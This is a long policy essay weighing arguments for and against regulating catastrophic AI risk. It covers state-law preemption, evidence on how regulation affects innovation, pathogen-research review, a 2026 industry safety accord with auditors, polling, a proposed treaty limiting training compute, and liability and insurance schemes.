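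The claim about leading companies is another charge of perversity, that a rule meant to restrain powerful companies would entrench them. It assumes that small firms would carry the same burden as large ones. That may be true of the GDPR, but legislators can write rules that put less burden on small firms. A Utah bill of 2026 applied only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). It would not have covered a start-up that builds a product on someone else's model. A critic who makes this charge against such a bill would need to show that small developers would still lose customers or investment because of it.

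### Competition with China

American opponents of AI rules often say that if the United States slows down, China will win. This argument combines the futility claim that Chinese developers would create the danger anyway with the jeopardy claim that America would lose its lead. It holds only if the rule would slow American developers noticeably, China would not slow down too, and a Chinese lead would be worse than the danger the rule reduces.

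Whether the first premise is true depends on the rule. Suppose American companies are six months ahead and a safety audit delays them by two weeks. Their lead shrinks by about a twelfth. If the same delay affects twelve models in a row and never overlaps with other work, nearly the whole lead disappears. The Utah bill would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Neither requirement makes a company wait before releasing a model, so anyone who opposes them because of competition with China has to explain how they would cause a delay.

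There is little public evidence for or against the second premise. China and European countries signed a declaration in favour of "responsible" AI at the Paris summit, but the United States refused (Broadband Breakfast's *JD Vance Rails Against 'Excessive' AI Regulation in a Rebuke to Europe* (2025)). China gave up nothing by signing, so its signature is weak evidence of restraint. Still, it is a reason not to treat China's refusal as certain before anyone has proposed terms that inspectors could verify.

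People who agree about the first two premises can still disagree about the third, because their view of it depends on which catastrophe they fear. Which country builds AI first matters little if the main danger is a system that nobody can control, but a great deal if the main danger is a government that uses AI to rule without its people's consent.

A government can also protect a technological lead by restricting chip exports, without giving up safety rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that members of Congress pushed for stricter export controls after allegations that an Nvidia customer had helped supply restricted chips to China. Anyone who invokes China against safety audits but is relaxed about chip exports should explain why two weeks of auditing threatens the lead more than the exports do.

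### The dispute over state AI laws

The American technology industry has spent two years asking Washington to override, or "preempt," state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. A June 2026 House draft would override state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A letter opposing such a freeze was signed by 203 state lawmakers.

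The industry argues that regulation jeopardizes progress. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies, estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. About 94% of the saving therefore depends on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity, and CCIA's economist assumed both. Better evidence would compare similar businesses in states with strict and lenient laws. CCIA also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law, and the bills that failed impose no duties.

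*Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports a more persuasive example, which CCIA's chief executive, Matt Schruers, gave at a debate on December 1. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they could use to do it. Anyone can check this by reading the laws. But one consistent rule would resolve the conflict, whether it was strict or lenient. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, told the same audience that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them nationally. Companies would then have most of the consistency they ask for. The argument for uniformity supports a weak national standard only if someone also shows that the strong one does too much damage. It gave even less support to the 2025 moratorium, which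 would have suspended state rules without replacing them with a national one.

For catastrophic risk, the most important proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which two members of the House introduced in July 2026. It would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties were the core of the Utah bill, which died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable." Nobody can check such a judgment without knowing which provision is at fault and what harm it would do. In November one of the FRONTIER Act's sponsors proposed letting states keep laws more protective than the federal one. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points to a difficulty with this compromise, since someone has to decide whether a given state law is more protective.

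The Utah bill's sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, calls the states "laboratories of democracy." People who favour trial and error in technology, as Wildavsky did, have some reason to favour it in lawmaking too. A bad state law affects mainly one state, and legislators can repair it. Colorado rewrote its 2024 AI law in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the lawsuits against it. But a state can do little about a dangerous model trained elsewhere, and Fiefia would have the federal government handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. This is a good reason to pass a federal law, but not to suspend state laws before one exists.

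### What regulation has done to innovation

Vance's worry about innovation has better evidence behind it than most of these political arguments. The classic study is Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973). In 1962, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly in Europe, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. Peltzman estimated from the pattern of earlier years that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without the law, but the actual number averaged about 16. He found little sign that the law had kept useless drugs off the market, and estimated that it harmed patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending.

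A before-and-after comparison attributes to the law the effects of everything else that changed after 1962. Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), therefore compared the United States with Britain, whose rules were looser. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and threefold in Britain. If the threefold fall reflects causes common to both countries, such as the exhaustion of easy discoveries, the stricter American rules explain the remaining factor of two. That is still a large effect, but much smaller than the sixfold fall that a before-and-after comparison would attribute to the rules.

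French labour law allows a sharper test. A firm that reaches 50 employees takes on many extra duties, such as setting up a works council. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) found that firms just below this threshold were less likely to innovate. When demand for their exports grew, these firms also increased their patenting less than others did, presumably because growth would have taken them past 50 employees. A model fitted to the data implies that the rules reduce innovation in France by 5% to 6%. The reduction was in minor improvements, and the researchers found no similar effect on radical inventions.

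The GDPR, which took effect in 2018, seems to have done more harm than that. Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the store, and the number of new ones fell by half. The researchers estimate that the law will eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third. This supports Vance's complaint, but the law covered so many apps at once that there was no good comparison group, and the study did not put a value on the privacy people gained.

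The legal scholar Anu Bradford thinks people exaggerate the conflict between regulation and innovation. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that Europe trails the United States in technology mainly because of its fragmented market, lack of venture capital, harsh bankruptcy laws and weaker record of attracting foreign talent. Her explanation is plausible, but comparing Europe with the United States cannot show how much each cause contributes. Her argument is also compatible with the app study, because regulation can do real damage without being the main reason Europe is behind. Hirschman warned reformers against the phrase "false choice" because people who believe a reform has no drawbacks will not look for them.

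### Applying the evidence to catastrophe

These studies measure how many new drugs, patents or apps are lost because of a rule. Only Peltzman tries to weigh that loss against the harm the rule prevents, and none of the studies covers a harm on the scale of a pandemic or extinction. The GDPR also applies to almost any business that handles Europeans' data, whereas the Utah bill would have applied to a handful of companies.

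Developers might keep their models just below 10²⁶ operations to avoid regulation, as French firms stay below 50 employees to avoid labour rules. Such avoidance is pure waste under a labour law, but it could be part of the benefit of a safety rule if models below the threshold are less dangerous. If developers can reach the same capabilities with less computing, staying below the threshold defeats the purpose of the rule.

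A safety rule can be worth having even if it greatly slows innovation, provided it prevents enough harm. Suppose a rule slows all progress towards superintelligence, so that ten years' work takes longer. Since 62 million people die each year and 8.2 billion are alive, we can calculate how much the rule would have to lower the risk of extinction to save more lives than it loses.

| Effect of the rule | Delay | Most lives lost to the delay | Break-even cut in extinction risk |
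|---|---|---|---|
| Progress is 1% slower | 5 weeks | 6 million | 0.08 percentage points |
| Progress is 6% slower, roughly the French estimate | 8 months | 40 million | 0.5 points |
| Progress is 50% slower, like the fall in new apps | 10 years | 620 million | 7.6 points |

These are again upper limits, because they assume that superintelligence would end all deaths at once. At Hubinger's 10% risk, a rule as damaging as the GDPR appears to have been for apps would have to remove three-quarters of the danger, and one like the French labour law only a twentieth. Nobody has measured which precedent an AI audit resembles, but a duty to publish a plan and report accidents is unlikely to halve the speed of research.

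### The record of false alarms

Opponents of regulation often argue that earlier alarms were wrong. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner reviewed this argument in the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013). They collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms and looked for those in which governments had acted against a danger that turned out not to exist. They found four: the 1976 swine flu in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a fungus that attacks maize. In most of the others, the danger was real, scientists were still arguing about it, or governments had never acted.

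The four cases do not show that only 5% of alarms are false, because Hansen and Tickner started from critics' lists, which are not a random sample of warnings. They also did not count unresolved cases as mistakes, though some of those dangers may turn out to be imaginary. An alarm can also be false without leading to a mistaken rule, if no government acted on it. Their review is better evidence about the critics, who had evidently called many alarms false without checking.

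False alarms can do harm too. In 1976 the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people against a flu that never spread beyond one army base, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of a paralysing nerve disorder for every 100,000 people who received it. But some warnings look false only because people acted on them. In 1987 governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which is part of the reason the predicted wave of skin cancers never came.

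The broadest version of the argument is that humanity has survived everything so far. This is strong evidence that the risk from natural dangers is low. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses our species' survival over 200,000 years to calculate that the natural risk of extinction is almost certainly below one in 14,000 a year. But this limit covers only dangers present throughout that time, such as asteroids and volcanoes. Two or more countries have had nuclear weapons for only 77 years. As with the laboratory accidents, dividing three by the number of years without a nuclear war shows that the record cannot rule out a yearly risk of almost 4%. We have no years of experience with superintelligence, and humanity's survival before it existed is not evidence that it is safe.

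### Applying the same tests to alarm

Hirschman found that reformers have their own versions of the three patterns. They claim that disaster will follow unless we act at once, that history is on their side, or that a reform will support every other good cause. He thought the threat of disaster was the easiest of these to give up. He agreed with the economist Gunnar Myrdal that reformers should defend their policies as right and just.

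The advice to leave disaster out of the argument works better for pensions than for pandemics. The case for banning mirror bacteria rests entirely on preventing a disaster, so its supporters have to mention it. They can still be held to the same standard as Andreessen. "Stop AI or everyone dies" has at least three unstated premises: that the disaster is likely without the ban, that the ban would prevent it, and that enforcing the ban would not do comparable damage. Evidence for the first does not establish the other two. Activists who say that safety and innovation always go together are making the last of Hirschman's claims, and should say which useful products their rules would delay.

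Critics also charge that extinction warnings are marketing. Schneier on Security (2023) describes a debate in which business revenue motivates some factions and national security motivates others, and urges lawmakers to look for the subtext. The charge can mean that companies exaggerate the danger to make their product seem powerful, or that they want rules that would keep out smaller rivals. These two claims need different evidence. Andreessen made the second in June 2023 with a comparison that economists often use. When American states banned the sale of alcohol, Baptists supported the law on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported it because it was good for business.

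If the warnings were only advertising, a company would probably stop issuing them once they became expensive. Anthropic announced a pause in releasing new models less than two weeks after its shares began trading, which is some evidence that its warnings were more than advertising, although a reputation for caution can also be valuable. If the second charge is right, companies will lobby for rules their rivals cannot meet. The Center for AI Safety accuses Anthropic of the reverse, trying to weaken the bills in California and New York. If that is true, Anthropic behaved like an ordinary business that dislikes regulation.

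A more direct test is whether people with nothing to sell give the same warning. Coxon gave up shares in Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the danger. There are financial motives on the other side too, since Andreessen's firm invests in AI companies and CCIA represents its members. Such motives are a good reason to ask for evidence, but not to reject it.

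### Bottlenecks and the middle position

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to be transformative, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and so set the pace of change. They reject the assumption, which boosters and alarmists often share, that superintelligence would transform society almost at once. Their view grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay that compares AI with electricity and the internet.

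Kapoor and colleagues criticise two opposite mistakes. Many heads of AI companies, and some of their fiercest critics, ignore the obstacles between an invention and its effects. Other people treat existing institutions as fixed and try to protect them, for instance by resisting self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers. Both mistakes appear in debates about medicine, where enthusiasts predict that superintelligence will soon cure nearly all diseases and sceptics reply that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues accept the sceptics' point but ask how to make trials faster, perhaps by testing some drugs in computer simulations.

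If they are right, the manifesto is wrong about where most of the lives are lost, and a law that speeds up safe trials might save more people than a faster race would. Their position supports Vance's complaint about rules that block safe, proven uses of AI, because those rules do immediate harm. It weakens his case against rules that delay untested systems, since such delays may do much less harm.

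Harmful uses of a technology often face fewer obstacles than beneficial ones. A new drug needs a regulator's approval, but a criminal can use AI to break into a hospital's computers without permission. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they want governments to put more effort into resilience, which they consider the most neglected defence. Better hospital security and faster vaccine production would be useful whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. The case for relying on resilience depends on how likely an irrecoverable catastrophe is. To test one route to such a catastrophe, AI that automates AI research, Kapoor and colleagues plan to give AI agents long, open-ended research projects regularly as models improve. In the first results, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

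## Deciding who may accept the risk for everyone

Rejecting a regulation can leave the decision to the developer. If no outside body can stop a dangerous project, its developer accepts the risk for everyone by going ahead. The table compares the bodies that could make the decision.

| Who decides | Whom they represent | What they know | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientists in the field | Themselves and their colleagues | The technical details | Their own work, if colleagues cooperate |
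| A government agency that funds research | The citizens of one country | What applicants disclose | Work it pays for |
| A company's board, advised by auditors | Mainly shareholders | The company's systems, including unpublished tests | The company's own projects |
| Voters | The adults of one country | What developers and journalists tell them | Nothing directly, but they can replace a government |
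| A coalition of governments | Its members' citizens, some of whom cannot vote | What inspectors and spies find | Work in member countries, and some elsewhere |
| Courts | Nobody, since they apply the law | The evidence in the case | A project that breaks an existing law |

The people who know most about a project usually represent very few of those it endangers.

### Scientists judging themselves

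In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. They feared, for example, that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape and spread. The following February about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide which experiments to allow.

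They agreed to resume most of the work, with precautions matched to the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed little more than ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier ones needed sealed facilities and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Scientists would not yet transfer genes from highly dangerous pathogens, copy genes for toxins, or grow large volumes of bacteria that made harmful products.

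The organisers kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. Journalists attended, but nobody represented the people who might catch an escaped microbe. The agreement had no legal force until 1976, when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned it into guidelines for its grant holders, which private companies could ignore. In August 2026, NIH proposed a replacement that would cover all biohazards and remove paperwork for low-risk research (*Request for Comment*, 2026).

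Recombinant DNA research has since produced insulin and many other medicines, and has caused no known epidemic. The scientists at Asilomar did restrict work that could have made their careers, which counts against the view that experts always excuse themselves. But they had advantages that AI developers lack, since their field was small, a delay of several months did little harm, and one agency paid for much of the research. In 2017 AI researchers met at the same centre and adopted 23 principles, one of which was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the principles, but no funder made them a condition of funding, and both men went on to lead companies racing to develop AI.

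### Government review of pathogen research

The 2014 US funding pause covered experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals through the air. *U.S. Government Gain-of-Function Deliberative Process and Research Funding Pause* (2014) allowed an agency head to exempt work that was urgently necessary for public health or national security. Officials could only ask scientists with existing grants or private money to stop. They expected a new policy within a year, but the pause lasted until December 2017, when new rules replaced it (NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017)).

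Under those rules, the agency that wanted to fund an experiment also decided whether to refer it for extra review. HHS, the US health department, reviewed only four projects. Its advice was not binding (The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says*). Congress's auditors could not tell from the policy how the department reached its decisions (GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023)).

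A stricter policy was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days and to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), also called for a strategy on privately funded research within 180 days. The new policy appeared in July 2026, more than 14 months after the order, and a working group was still to explore privately funded research.

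The United States has no general law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties, and outside a programme for listed dangerous agents, federal rules mostly do not cover private research, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). A body that controls only funding cannot stop privately funded research.

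The US government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) fixes one fault of the 2017 rules. Researchers must state in writing whether their work could count as dangerous, and a single independent body will review the doubtful cases. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements that declare work harmless. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. However, the reviewers will be officials and specialists. The policy encourages universities to put local residents on their own review panels but does not require it.

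The policy bans funding for seven kinds of result, such as easier transmission or resistance to useful drugs, where the consequences for society could be serious. Yet officials say they are not prohibiting work to develop essential medical products, and that reviewers should weigh a project's contribution to them. Research on drug resistance, which Casagrande found essential for developing antivirals, could therefore be either banned or allowed. Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted tighter controls, thinks the policy could prove anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The virologist Wain-Hobson (2026) is more favourable in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcoming case-by-case review because no list can anticipate everything researchers might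 make.

The 2025 suspension continues until agencies have published their guidance and the review body exists. The policy gives two deadlines for the guidance, 120 days in one passage (November 17, 2026) and 180 in another (January 16, 2027). Meanwhile, 40 projects remain suspended. About half concern tuberculosis, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can treat it, so stopping this work probably prevents few pandemics. Government review can therefore be too broad for public laboratories while being too weak for private ones.

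### Companies and the auditors they hire

For AI, the US government has relied on promises. On September 29, 2026 leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's name for all AI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls on what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
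2. An internal team that checks those controls.
3. An external auditor or evaluator who assesses them independently.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

The accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing" (CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*).

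In December the companies agreed that each will form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31. By January 31, 2027, each will have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the companies also have not agreed on a common auditor or testing method.

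Outside auditors will see things that regulators and the public cannot, so the accord improves on companies checking themselves. But the auditors' job is to check whether the controls work as intended. A company willing to accept a 10% risk of extinction could pass such an audit if its controls held the risk at 10%. Each company will also choose its own auditor. American companies choose their financial auditors too, but those auditors apply common accounting standards. And after auditors missed the fraud at the energy company Enron, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect them.

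*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for arrangements like this. A company should name the person responsible for each decision, give the date the arrangement takes effect, publish a number that outsiders can check, and show that someone has used or tested the power to stop. So far the accord supplies only dates. The paper also observes that outside evaluators can look and warn but cannot stop anything.

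As a first step, they ask companies only to publish who holds which power and how long each company spends building and checking. One company could do this without slowing down or waiting for its rivals. Publication alone would not stop a launch, so they want contracts and laws to follow. They note that banking supervision also began as an agreement among the banks.

The administration may go further. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of its AI task force, has suggested that auditors report to company boards while officials remain able to verify and enforce compliance (MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*). The task force will also consider whether the law should require companies to report security breaches, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objects that the task force has no authorisation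 from Congress. Without that authorisation, a later president could easily drop the arrangement.

### What the public wants, and what polls can show

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and tens of thousands of others signed the statement.

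The two conditions complement each other because the public cannot judge the engineering and scientists cannot consent on its behalf. But the statement defines neither condition. If 80% of AI researchers thought a system safe and 20% thought it would probably kill everyone, most people would hesitate to call that a consensus. Researchers are already divided about the risk. In a 2023 survey of those who had published at leading AI conferences, 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task.

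The institute released the statement alongside a poll of 2,000 American adults, in which 64% thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The 64% combines people who want a permanent ban with people who would allow the technology after a proof of safety, and the second group may accept much weaker evidence than campaigners would. The question also left out any drawbacks of delay, and few people would object to waiting for proof if there were none.

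A Gallup poll from the same year did include a tradeoff. In it, 80% of Americans wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, while 9% preferred speed. This is better evidence that people will give something up for safety, but "more slowly" might mean a month or a decade, and respondents did not have to consider lost cures or a Chinese lead. A more useful poll would specify both sides of the choice, for example a five-year delay to a cancer treatment in exchange for cutting a 10% risk of extinction to 5%. Even then, respondents would have thought about the choice for only a minute or two.

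Cambridge, Massachusetts, tried a slower method in 1976, when Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA. The city council asked for a moratorium and appointed a board of residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended letting the research proceed with more safeguards than NIH required, and the council made this law. But the decision covered only one city, and the scientists could discuss their evidence openly. A similar panel on superintelligence would need members from many countries and access to tests that companies keep secret.

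### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed plan for such a prohibition is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might need a couple of years to catch up. They therefore want the two powers to lead a coalition that nearly every other state joins.

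The coalition would ban developers from training a model with more than 10²⁴ operations, monitor training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones alone. The upper limit is a hundredth of the threshold in the Utah bill and about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. People could keep using existing models. To enforce the limits, the coalition would track the production of AI chips and require anyone who owns more than 16 top-end chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, to keep them in monitored facilities.

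Since better algorithms could let developers get around limits on computing, the coalition would also ban some research and check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. It could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their projects.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, exposing sensitive information to inspectors, and imposing losses on industry and financial markets, potentially for decades. It would also create some opportunities for authoritarian rule, though they think fewer than the present course does. They accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

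This coalition could stop more than any other body considered here, but it is less satisfactory in whom it would represent. The United States and China have about a fifth of the world's people, and most of those people live under a government they cannot vote out. The two powers would control the executive council at first, so they would decide when superintelligence had become safe enough to build, and perhaps who built it. Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly. But countries such as Indonesia or Nigeria might reasonably ask for a vote on lifting the ban, even if they had none on the technical limits.

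Rivals have accepted intrusive inspection before. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to let each other's inspectors into their missile sites. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, but large AI projects need thousands of specialised chips that few companies can make. The plan becomes harder to enforce as chips spread and algorithms improve.

### Whether the developer can pay

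Liability law offers a different check if it makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, because they then have to weigh that harm against their profits. Compulsory insurance makes them pay for the risk before any accident, through a premium set by an insurer that stands to lose its own money if it misjudges the danger. If a developer cannot buy cover at a price it is willing to pay, going ahead without it would in effect leave the public to insure the developer for free.

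Legal liability fails as a check when the damage exceeds what the developer owns, or when extinction leaves nobody to sue. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a launch with a 1% chance of doing $20 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $200 billion, but the company cannot lose more than everything it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 billion. If it expects to earn more than $10 billion from the launch, it gains by going ahead, even if the public would lose heavily on average.

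The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed collecting the money earlier, through punitive damages in smaller accidents. Suppose one kind of failure causes 100 smaller accidents for every $20 trillion disaster. Adding $200 billion to the damages for each smaller accident would charge developers for the whole expected harm. However, courts would have to estimate that ratio, and a company might go bankrupt after a few such judgments. The method also works only if smaller accidents happen before the disaster.

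Nuclear power raised the same difficulty in the 1950s. American companies would not build reactors without insurance, and insurers would cover only $60 million per plant. A 1957 government study estimated that the worst accident could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion in property damage. That year Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which provided another $500 million in government coverage and capped total liability at $560 million. Victims of the worst accident would have received about 8% of their property losses.

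Congress has since moved most of the burden to the industry. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of every large reactor in the country contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, which brings the limit to roughly $16 billion. After a serious accident, victims do not have to prove negligence. Congress has promised to consider further help if damages exceed the limit. The Fukushima disaster in Japan has cost about ten times the American limit.

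The shared payment is worth copying, because it gives each operator a reason to care about the others' safety. The cap is worse, because it makes the public the insurer. When insurers declined the full risk, Congress removed operators' liability above the cap and let the reactors go ahead. But Congress did this openly, by statute, and reactors also needed a licence. AI companies have no such licence, even though Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. If six companies each promised $100 billion to a common fund, it could pay for 60,000 deaths at the $10 million value that US agencies place on a life. That would cover a bad accident, but only a tiny fraction of the deaths in a pandemic.

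### Warning the public and going to court

Anthropic told its investors this because American securities law requires companies that sell shares to tell buyers about the main risks. Chakravorti (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the law protects investors, so a prospectus covers harm to others only as far as it might become a cost to the company. He proposes that Anthropic also publish a "Public Risk Statement" about the harm its products could do to everyone else. As a public benefit corporation, the company must already balance shareholders' interests against those of people its conduct affects.

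Most of his examples are ordinary harms, such as a doctor who loses skills by relying on an algorithm, but the idea applies even more strongly to catastrophe. An investor can decline to buy shares after reading the warnings, or sue if the information was false, but a farmer in Malawi can do neither. A public statement of the company's own risk estimate, the range of opinion among its staff and its safety test results would not let her opt out, but it would help voters, journalists and judges. Companies may resist because candour can be expensive. Anthropic's prospectus, for example, lists the danger that plaintiffs will use its public statements about AI risk against it.

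The legal journalist Kang (2026) asked whether anyone could sue to stop an AI catastrophe before it happened. American courts usually require a plaintiff to show an injury that has occurred or is imminent, that the defendant is responsible for it, and that a ruling would help. In 2008 two men sued the US government in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. An appeals court rejected the case in 2010 because their fear was speculative and the government did not control the collider.

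Someone suing an AI company would have better evidence, since people who work there say the danger is real. The company could reply that its rivals would go ahead anyway, so stopping it would not protect the plaintiff. A judge would also have to weigh disputed probabilities without any law that sets a limit on acceptable risk.

Courts do better when a statute gives them something definite to enforce. In 1984 a federal judge halted a field test of genetically modified bacteria meant to protect crops from frost, because NIH had approved the test without the environmental review the law required. He did not find that the bacteria were dangerous, and the test went ahead in 1987. If Congress required an independent safety review before a company trained its most powerful AI models, a judge could stop a company that skipped it. Anthropic's draft federal bill is an attempt to give courts that power.

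### Conditions for a legitimate decision

A decision to accept a catastrophic risk for everyone should meet at least these conditions, all of which somebody disputes:

- **Someone other than the developer can stop the project.** Trump prefers to let AI companies police themselves.
- **The decision-makers publish the risk they are accepting and their evidence for it.** Gary Marcus doubts that anyone can put a meaningful number on the chance of extinction.
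- **People in other countries have a say.** Scher and colleagues would give control to two powers at first, because a larger council would act more slowly.
- **The limits bind competitors too.** Kupor argues that America cannot make its adversaries slow down, and Amodei considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely.
- **The developer pays for as much of the harm as it can.** Congress capped that duty for nuclear power because it wanted reactors built, and Kupor regards existing liability law as part of the answer for AI.
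- **The decision comes up for review on a fixed date.** Supporters of the October 2025 statement would keep their prohibition until its two conditions were met, however long that took.
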